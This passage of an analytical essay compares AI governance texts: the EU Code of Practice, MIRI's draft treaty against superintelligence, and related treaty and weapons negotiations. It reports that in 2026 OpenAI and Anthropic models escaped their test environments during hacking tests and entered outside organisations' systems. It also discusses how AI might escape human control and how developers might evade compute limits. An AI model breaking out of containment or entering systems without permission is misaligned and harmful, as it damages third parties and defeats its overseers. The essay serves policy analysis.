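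This weakened the advantage the Act had given the drafters. A company that refused to sign still had legal duties, and Nemitz and Oueslati pointed out that the Commission could make the code generally valid without any signatures. But if officials saw a missing signature as a political failure, a company could bargain as though the drafters had no such advantage.

In February 2025, months before the text was final, Meta announced that it would not sign the code, and it did not. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral committed to sign, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. The Commission's list, as quoted by AI for Less Suffering, also includes Cohere and IBM. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

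This is a good result for a voluntary text. The drafters expected the safety chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, so a few signatories make up much of that group.

### Work for the drafters' own profession

The clause on outside evaluation creates paid work for people who test AI models, and some drafters came from that field or close to it. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes Samwald as having done good work on evaluations. Two vice-chairs, Nitarshan Rajkumar and Alexander Zacherl, had helped build the British government's AI safety institute, which tests models. A third, Markus Anderljung, worked at GovAI, an AI policy research centre.

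The code's criteria for evaluation teams suit such people. Teams should have relevant expertise, shown for example by a doctorate, recognised publications or a few years of work in the field. In their position paper, the companies complained that an earlier version of these criteria favoured one type of assessor.

On the day the code was published, its drafters issued a statement urging the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, offer much higher pay to technical experts and set up a new unit to study trends in advanced AI. They were asking for more jobs in their own profession, although an understaffed office could hardly check the companies' reports.

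None of this is strong evidence of capture. The code names no organisation that must do the testing, unlike the Geneva Conventions, which name the ICRC. An evaluator must also be financially independent of the company, and groups with no testing business wanted the requirement too. The bigger risk is that people who have spent years designing tests may trust them too much, and the code relies heavily on tests. Experience should eventually show whether outside evaluators find dangers that companies missed.

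Evaluators have also helped companies put the code into practice. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published a sample *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) that any company can copy and adapt. It includes a section on independent outside assessors.

### The first inquiries

The code had its first serious test in 2026. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that, during tests of hacking ability, their models had broken out of the test environments, reached the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. In October the AI Office asked both companies for more information, according to Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026).

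*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was still studying the two companies' answers and could open formal investigations that month. The incidents had affected the AI platform Hugging Face and three other firms. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales.

The drafters partly foresaw this kind of incident. The second draft told companies to concentrate on deaths, injuries, infrastructure and damage, but the third added a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, and the final text also has one. However, the chapter's security appendix recommends isolated test environments mainly to stop a model from stealing its own weights, the numbers that make it work, whereas in the 2026 incidents models attacked outsiders during tests.

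It is also unclear whether the law covers these tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about the Act's reach, and some argue that its research exemption applies. The code commits signatories to managing risks throughout a model's development, including before release. If those lawyers are right, this commitment can't be enforced under the Act in these cases, because a body drafting under a mandate can interpret the law it works under but can't extend it.

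So far, signing the code has not protected either company from scrutiny. That counts against the idea that the code merely shields the companies, though the Commission had not fined anyone by early December.

The code has also become a standard for comparison outside its legal reach. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compared the practices of eight AI companies with the code's clause on outside evaluation. The companies included Meta, which had refused to sign the code, and three Chinese developers.

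### Keeping the rules up to date, and who writes the standards

The drafters wanted the Commission to review the code regularly, for example every two years, and to allow emergency updates in rare cases. They also warned that the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations, which they could not change themselves, could soon cover hundreds of models, although they had written the chapter for a handful of companies. CITES had a similar weakness because its text left "threatened with extinction" undefined, but its parties could fix this by resolution. Companies that have signed the code are not committed to an update unless they sign that too.

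Technical standards may eventually replace the code, and the third draft described the code as a possible bridge to them. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that the Act relies heavily on harmonised standards, which are written by European bodies such as the European Committee for Standardization (CEN). A company that follows an approved standard is legally presumed to comply, which is more than the code offers.

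The people who write standards are chosen differently from the code's drafters. CEN's members are national standards institutes, which send experts to its committees. Employers usually pay for those experts' time, so a large AI company can take part for years more easily than a charity or a university. The AI Office wanted drafters with no financial interest in the code, but an expert on a standards committee may work for a company that will have to follow the standard.

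The Center for Democracy & Technology noted that the Act lets the Commission write its own rules if a standard neglects fundamental rights. The center found it odd that the code's drafters could leave those rights optional when a standard could be rejected for the same omission.

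## Draft AI treaties written by researchers

The EU gave the drafters of its code a mandate, a deadline and a law to work under, but researchers who write AI treaties have none of these. No government is known to have adopted one of the researchers' drafts as a basis for negotiation, so there is no record of what states would change. Readers can still test whether the clauses would work, and one group has published enough versions of its draft to show what it changed.

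Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, published a draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. The researchers define superintelligence as AI that is much smarter than humans at every cognitive task. They believe it would probably escape human control, and they want to stop anyone from building it until it can be built safely, which could take decades.

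The four main authors don't claim to be treaty lawyers. An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its introduction says "we are not well-versed in international law" and calls the numbers guesses. The November report says that language models helped with the research and drafting, though people wrote the vast majority of the text.

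### What the agreement would do

MIRI's draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test a model against that definition, so the draft treats any unauthorised training beyond its numerical limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Unlike CITES, which left "threatened with extinction" without a threshold, the draft included a number for its hardest term to define from the start.

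The limits are based on the number of calculations used to train a model. Anyone may train freely below 10²². Developers need permission between 10²² and 10²⁴, and the agreement bans training above 10²⁴. For models that already exist when it takes effect, the agreement bans further training above 10²³, though people could keep using them. The main limit is deliberately below what companies were already using, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it by mid-2025.

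Software is easy to hide, so the draft mostly controls hardware. Each country would have to move every large cluster of AI chips into declared facilities within 120 days. A cluster counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, compares a cluster of that size to that of a well-funded university lab. Inspectors would use cameras, measure power consumption and rerun samples of the declared work. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

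Tracking new chips from the factory is probably the most practical part of the plan, because one company, ASML, makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC, makes around 90 per cent of those chips.

Countries outside the agreement would normally be refused AI chips and the equipment to make them. That changes what a government faces if it refuses a treaty, as American import bans did before CITES. A government that preferred no agreement at all might still join to keep its data centres running.

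### From a world agency to a council of two

The authors changed the governing body substantially within a few months.

| Subject | Book's version, 2025 | Report, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest body | A conference with one vote per state, which elects most of a 15-seat council | A council of the United States and China, which can admit others |
| How the council decides | Usually by majority | By consensus |
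| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Reported in advance; no answer within 30 days normally counts as approval | Written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Permitted training methods | No list | Only methods on an approved list |
| Main verifier | The new agency | The United States and China, with a technical body to coordinate them |

The book's version had already mentioned a narrow agreement between the two leading AI powers as an alternative. Scher and colleagues adopted it because it reflects who holds power over AI and because fewer governments would have to agree to each change. Like the ICRC in the 1940s, they wrote what they thought states would accept, but the ICRC had spent years asking governments. The people Scher and colleagues thank by name come mostly from MIRI and other AI safety groups.

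The change makes the draft more acceptable to the United States and China but less acceptable to other governments. Amendments take effect once the council agrees on them. Under treaty law, an amendment normally doesn't bind a member that hasn't accepted it, but a treaty can provide otherwise, and this one does. If Brazil or India joined, it would be agreeing to whatever the United States and China later decided. It would have the right to submit recommendations and attend a review conference every three years.

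### Clauses borrowed from arms control

Each article comes with a list of precedents, and much of the wording is adapted from older treaties.

| Clause | Model | What MIRI's authors changed |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical cap | The 1974 limit of 150 kilotons on underground nuclear tests | The cap is on training calculations |
| Lists of what each side owns | START I, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet nuclear weapons | A register of chip clusters, updated every 90 days |
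| No interference with satellites and other monitoring | The 1972 treaty on missile defences | Little |
| Time to answer another member's concern | Ten days in the Chemical Weapons Convention | Five days |
| Inspection of a suspicious site | The Chemical Weapons Convention | The council must approve it by consensus |
| Withdrawal | 90 days' notice in the Chemical Weapons Convention | Twelve months' notice, and the state must give up its chip clusters or disable them |

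MIRI's draft borrows its inspection clause from the Chemical Weapons Convention but makes inspections easier to block. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's council votes to stop it, while MIRI's draft requires both the United States and China to agree, so either could block a search of its own territory. The book's version required only a majority of the 15 council members. Each country could still use spies and satellites, but short-notice inspections are meant for secret sites that those methods have only partly revealed.

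The most contentious article permits "Protective Actions" against anyone who tries to build superintelligence, including countries that never joined the treaty. Members would first try measures such as sanctions, except in an emergency. As a last resort they could sabotage or bomb data centres, and other members would promise not to retaliate. The article cites the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter recognises that right when an armed attack occurs, and training a model is hard to equate with an armed attack. The Charter also overrides any treaty that conflicts with it, so the article couldn't make an attack on a non-member lawful.

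Precedents such as the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme and the air strikes on Iran in 2025 don't fill this gap. They show that states have used force, but not whether they were entitled to. Scher and colleagues reply that an explicit threat deters better, and that an explicit clause can also set limits. Their clause forbids annexation and requires a public statement of when the attack will end. This is a fair argument about policy, but it doesn't solve the legal problem.

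The commentary also has smaller mistakes that a treaty lawyer would have caught quickly. It dates the treaty that created the International Criminal Court to 1988 instead of 1998, and it attributes the IAEA's Board of Governors to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Testing the training limit

The limit counts floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. It covers every stage of training that changes a model's internal settings, from the first pass over a huge dataset to later fine-tuning, but not the calculations needed to run the finished model.

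The number of chips determines how quickly someone could reach the limits. An H100 can do about 2 quadrillion (2 × 10¹⁵) simple calculations a second, and in practice a developer might get half of that. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that nobody has to declare, would then do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ a second. At that speed, the cluster would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² calculations, where permission is needed, and two years to reach 10²⁴, where training is banned.

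The two limits therefore fit the cluster size well. The limit on retraining existing models fits it less well, because the same undeclared cluster would reach 10²³ in about ten weeks. The definitions also don't make clear whether several training runs on one model are counted together. If they aren't, a developer could stay under a limit by splitting the work into several runs.

Better algorithms cause a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. Suppose a model takes 10²⁵ calculations to train when the agreement begins, a number that GPT-4 was the first model to exceed. If the trend continued and nobody changed the limits, training a model with the same ability would become legal in three years and need no permission in seven.

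| Years after the start | Calculations needed | Time on 16 H100s | Status under the original limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 20 years | Banned |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.2 years | Just banned |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 9 months | Needs permission |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10²² | 10 days | Needs permission |
| 7 | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 3 days | Unrestricted |

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the calculations needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

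To keep the limit up to date, the draft's technical body tests the models that developers train with permission and measures how capable a model trained with a given number of calculations can now be. It can then propose a new limit, which either the United States or China can veto. If waiting would be dangerous, the body's director-general can lower the limit at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. This is much faster than amending a normal treaty. It also improves on the position of the EU code's drafters, who could only warn that the law's threshold was becoming outdated. But to keep up with the trend, the limit would have to fall by two-thirds every year, and either country could veto each cut.

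Lowering the limit wouldn't help if inspectors couldn't find the chips. The authors think a data centre with 10,000 chips is relatively easy to locate, one with 1,000 may or may not be, and clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. After a few years of progress, the limit would have to cover clusters too small to detect, and eventually home computers. The authors don't think monitoring people's own computers would be morally desirable, even if it were feasible.

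MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* is meant partly for negotiators who might later change the thresholds. A reader responding to MIRI objected that no limit on computing could be enforced if superintelligence needed only 10²⁰ calculations, which a single H100 could do in a little over a day. Nobody has shown that so few calculations could be enough, but the possibility can't be ruled out.

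Other researchers defend compute thresholds for a more modest purpose. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute is currently the most suitable way to pick out models that deserve further scrutiny. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a legal analysis, likewise describes such thresholds as imperfect but among the best options for this. A crude measure does little harm when it only triggers a closer look. MIRI's draft uses it to ban training outright, so a mistake does much more harm, although the technical body could exempt uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Schuett (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked experts about 98 statements and found them divided on what role training compute thresholds should play.

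### Who decides what research is banned

The draft also restricts some research, because better algorithms would undermine the limits. The restrictions cover methods that would "significantly increase model capabilities", ways to train models across scattered computers, and better AI chips. A division of the technical body, with a representative from each member, would classify each restricted topic as monitored or banned. Members could not allow anyone to fund, teach or publish banned work. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease, would remain legal.

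One sympathetic reader, commenting online, summed up the article as a committee that decides what counts as research towards human-level AI, which is then banned. The reader welcomed the attempt and had no better idea, but the summary points to a weakness in the article, which has no test for "significantly" and so is less precise than the training limit. A statistician who found a faster way to fit large models might not know whether the work was illegal until the committee ruled.

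Scher and colleagues argue that a fixed definition would quickly go out of date and that officials already make such decisions about nuclear secrets. A 1946 American law makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even someone outside the government. The authors acknowledge that courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. One of them has also conceded in online discussion that the team doesn't yet have good answers about the details of the draft's article on research.

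To enforce the research ban, the draft suggests that American and Chinese officials interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The authors estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical, so tracking the most important ones is conceivable. A few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers would be much harder to spot. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier draft, Scher (2025) called checking compliance with the research ban one of the plan's weak points.

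An authoritarian government could use such powers. The authors argue that the alternative is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence it could control, ten people or fewer might hold unrivalled power. That argument is persuasive only to readers who already think superintelligence is close.

### No exit plan and no political will

Some people who share MIRI's fears still oppose the draft. They would let companies keep building more capable AI under strict supervision, and use that AI to speed up safety research. In their view, MIRI's agreement would slow this research too, might collapse before it produced anything, and has no plan for ending the ban.

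The report lists possible conditions for lifting the restrictions, including years of success in AI safety research and an internationally monitored project to build advanced AI. Defenders add that people who know more than anyone does now should decide when to lift them. But the draft treaty's articles omit these conditions and have unlimited duration. Either the United States or China could keep the ban indefinitely by refusing to relax it. CITES has a similar gap for species that recover.

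The authors argue that the first AI systems capable of doing safety research may already be too dangerous to trust. They also warn that limits on training won't be enough once existing models can do much AI research themselves, because governments would then also have to control how people use those models. They judged in August 2025 that models hadn't clearly reached that point. Models have improved greatly since then, so the draft may already need another article to cover their use.

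MIRI concedes that governments don't want such an agreement, but argues that political will often seems absent until it suddenly appears, for example after an alarming near miss. The report therefore suggests reaching one in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to launch AI cyberattacks on each other's power grids and hospitals, then tell each other about major training runs, and only later negotiate limits. The ICRC's 1956 rules on bombing offer some support for this argument. Governments shelved them, but many of their ideas reached a treaty in 1977. However, that took 21 years, and a limit on training calculations goes out of date much faster than a rule about bombing cities.

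### Two other drafts

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published a shorter treaty in 2023, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*. Its main provision also bans training AI systems with more than a set number of calculations. Members would test emergency plans, protect whistleblowers, open new channels of communication and promise to avoid an arms race. The treaty leaves the agency that would enforce it to later negotiations. This makes the text easier to sign but harder to judge, because whether states trust a cap depends mostly on who checks it. MIRI's draft at least describes who would do the checking, so others can criticise the proposal.

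*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, reviews earlier proposals and suggests a conditional treaty. Companies could continue above a threshold, but only under close oversight. Auditors would examine the model, the company's security and its management, and a network of government AI safety institutes could pause the work if the risk was unacceptable. This requires less of governments than a ban, and some already have such institutes. Crossing the threshold also only triggers scrutiny, which is the use of thresholds that Heim and Koessler defend. The difficulty is deciding what risk is unacceptable. A government may hesitate to pause its own leading company based on a judgement that experts dispute, whereas a fixed cap leaves less to argue about.

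### A drafting group without NGOs

States have also been writing AI treaties. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law in May 2024. Non-European countries, including the United States, Canada and Japan, also took part in the negotiations.

Campaign groups attended the early meetings as observers. In January 2023 the negotiating committee moved the drafting into a group open only to states that might join the convention. Euractiv reported that the United States had asked for this because it didn't want to reveal its positions to outsiders. The campaign groups could still comment at full meetings, but by then governments had usually worked out the wording among themselves.

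Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who took part in the process for civil society, told Reuters in 2024 that the convention had been "watered down" into broad principles. She criticised it for its national security exemptions and for treating companies more lightly than public authorities. Each member can either apply the convention's obligations to private companies or deal with those companies through other measures.

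It is hard to know how much of this happened because the meeting was closed. Governments that wanted to spare their companies would have wanted to do so in an open meeting too. But an open meeting can change what governments dare to insist on, as it did for Britain and France in 1949, when they feared looking inhumane. NGOs outside the room also can't advise a friendly delegation on which compromise to refuse, whereas the landmine campaigners at Oslo could at least hear every session.

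### Autonomous weapons and the word "negotiate"

The ICRC has taken its usual role in the talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. In 2021 it recommended that states ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. For the rest, it proposed limiting the kinds of target, the area and duration of an attack, and the situations in which armies may use them, and requiring that humans be able to step in.

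Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose consensus rule also prevented a total ban on landmines in 1996. A review conference in November 2026 was supposed to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty. In *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 of the convention's 128 members as supporting binding rules or open to them.

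Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes from Geneva how the wording weakened. He plainly favours a treaty, but his account is specific enough to check against the drafts. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon this had become a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed to understand. Overnight it became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by half past three. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

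Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and that states will then decide whether it should be binding. The United States preferred voluntary rules, while Russia argued that existing law was sufficient. The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward", but the ICRC regretted it.

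The deleted phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" describes exactly what the ICRC proposed. The ICRC has a mandate, legal expertise and the sympathy of most governments, but two objectors still blocked its ideas. Researchers with a better draft would also have failed in that forum. The states that want a treaty could leave the forum, as the supporters of the landmine ban did, and Løvold thinks they will have to.

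### Where a researchers' text could go

On 23 November 2026, two days after the weapons conference ended, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he was speaking at an AI safety summit in Barbados and wanted the framework to include independent oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements.

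The next day he told the Security Council to build on the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where every country has a voice, and on a scientific panel that gives every country the same evidence (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). The Dialogue is the obvious place for non-state experts to present a draft, but it is a forum for discussion, and governments would have to authorise a negotiation separately. The panel could help with technical terms, and a threshold it recommended would carry more weight than the same number from a campaign group.

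MIRI's current draft fits this route badly, because two countries in the Dialogue would make the rules and the rest would be asked to accept them. The version on the book's website, with one vote per state and an elected council, would have suited the UN better. The treaty by Scholefield and her colleagues is closest to what Guterres described, since it relies on testing and oversight and doesn't require anyone to stop.

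The two-country council would need direct talks between the United States and China. So far the American government has preferred a lighter approach. In September 2026, President Trump had technology executives sign an agreement that focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). The article also reports that leading figures linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX want AI development to slow down, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta don't.

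A coalition of willing states, like the one that banned landmines, could move fastest. It would help with shared testing and incident reports, which are useful even if some countries stay out, but it would do little for MIRI's purpose, because a single country outside the coalition could still build what its members had banned.

Governments are more likely to adopt parts of these drafts than a whole draft. Scher and colleagues expect this, and write that separate agreements would probably cover different subjects. Their chip register, whistleblower protections and method of counting calculations could each go into a modest agreement on transparency. The ban on research and the clause on military action would be the hardest to fit into any agreement.
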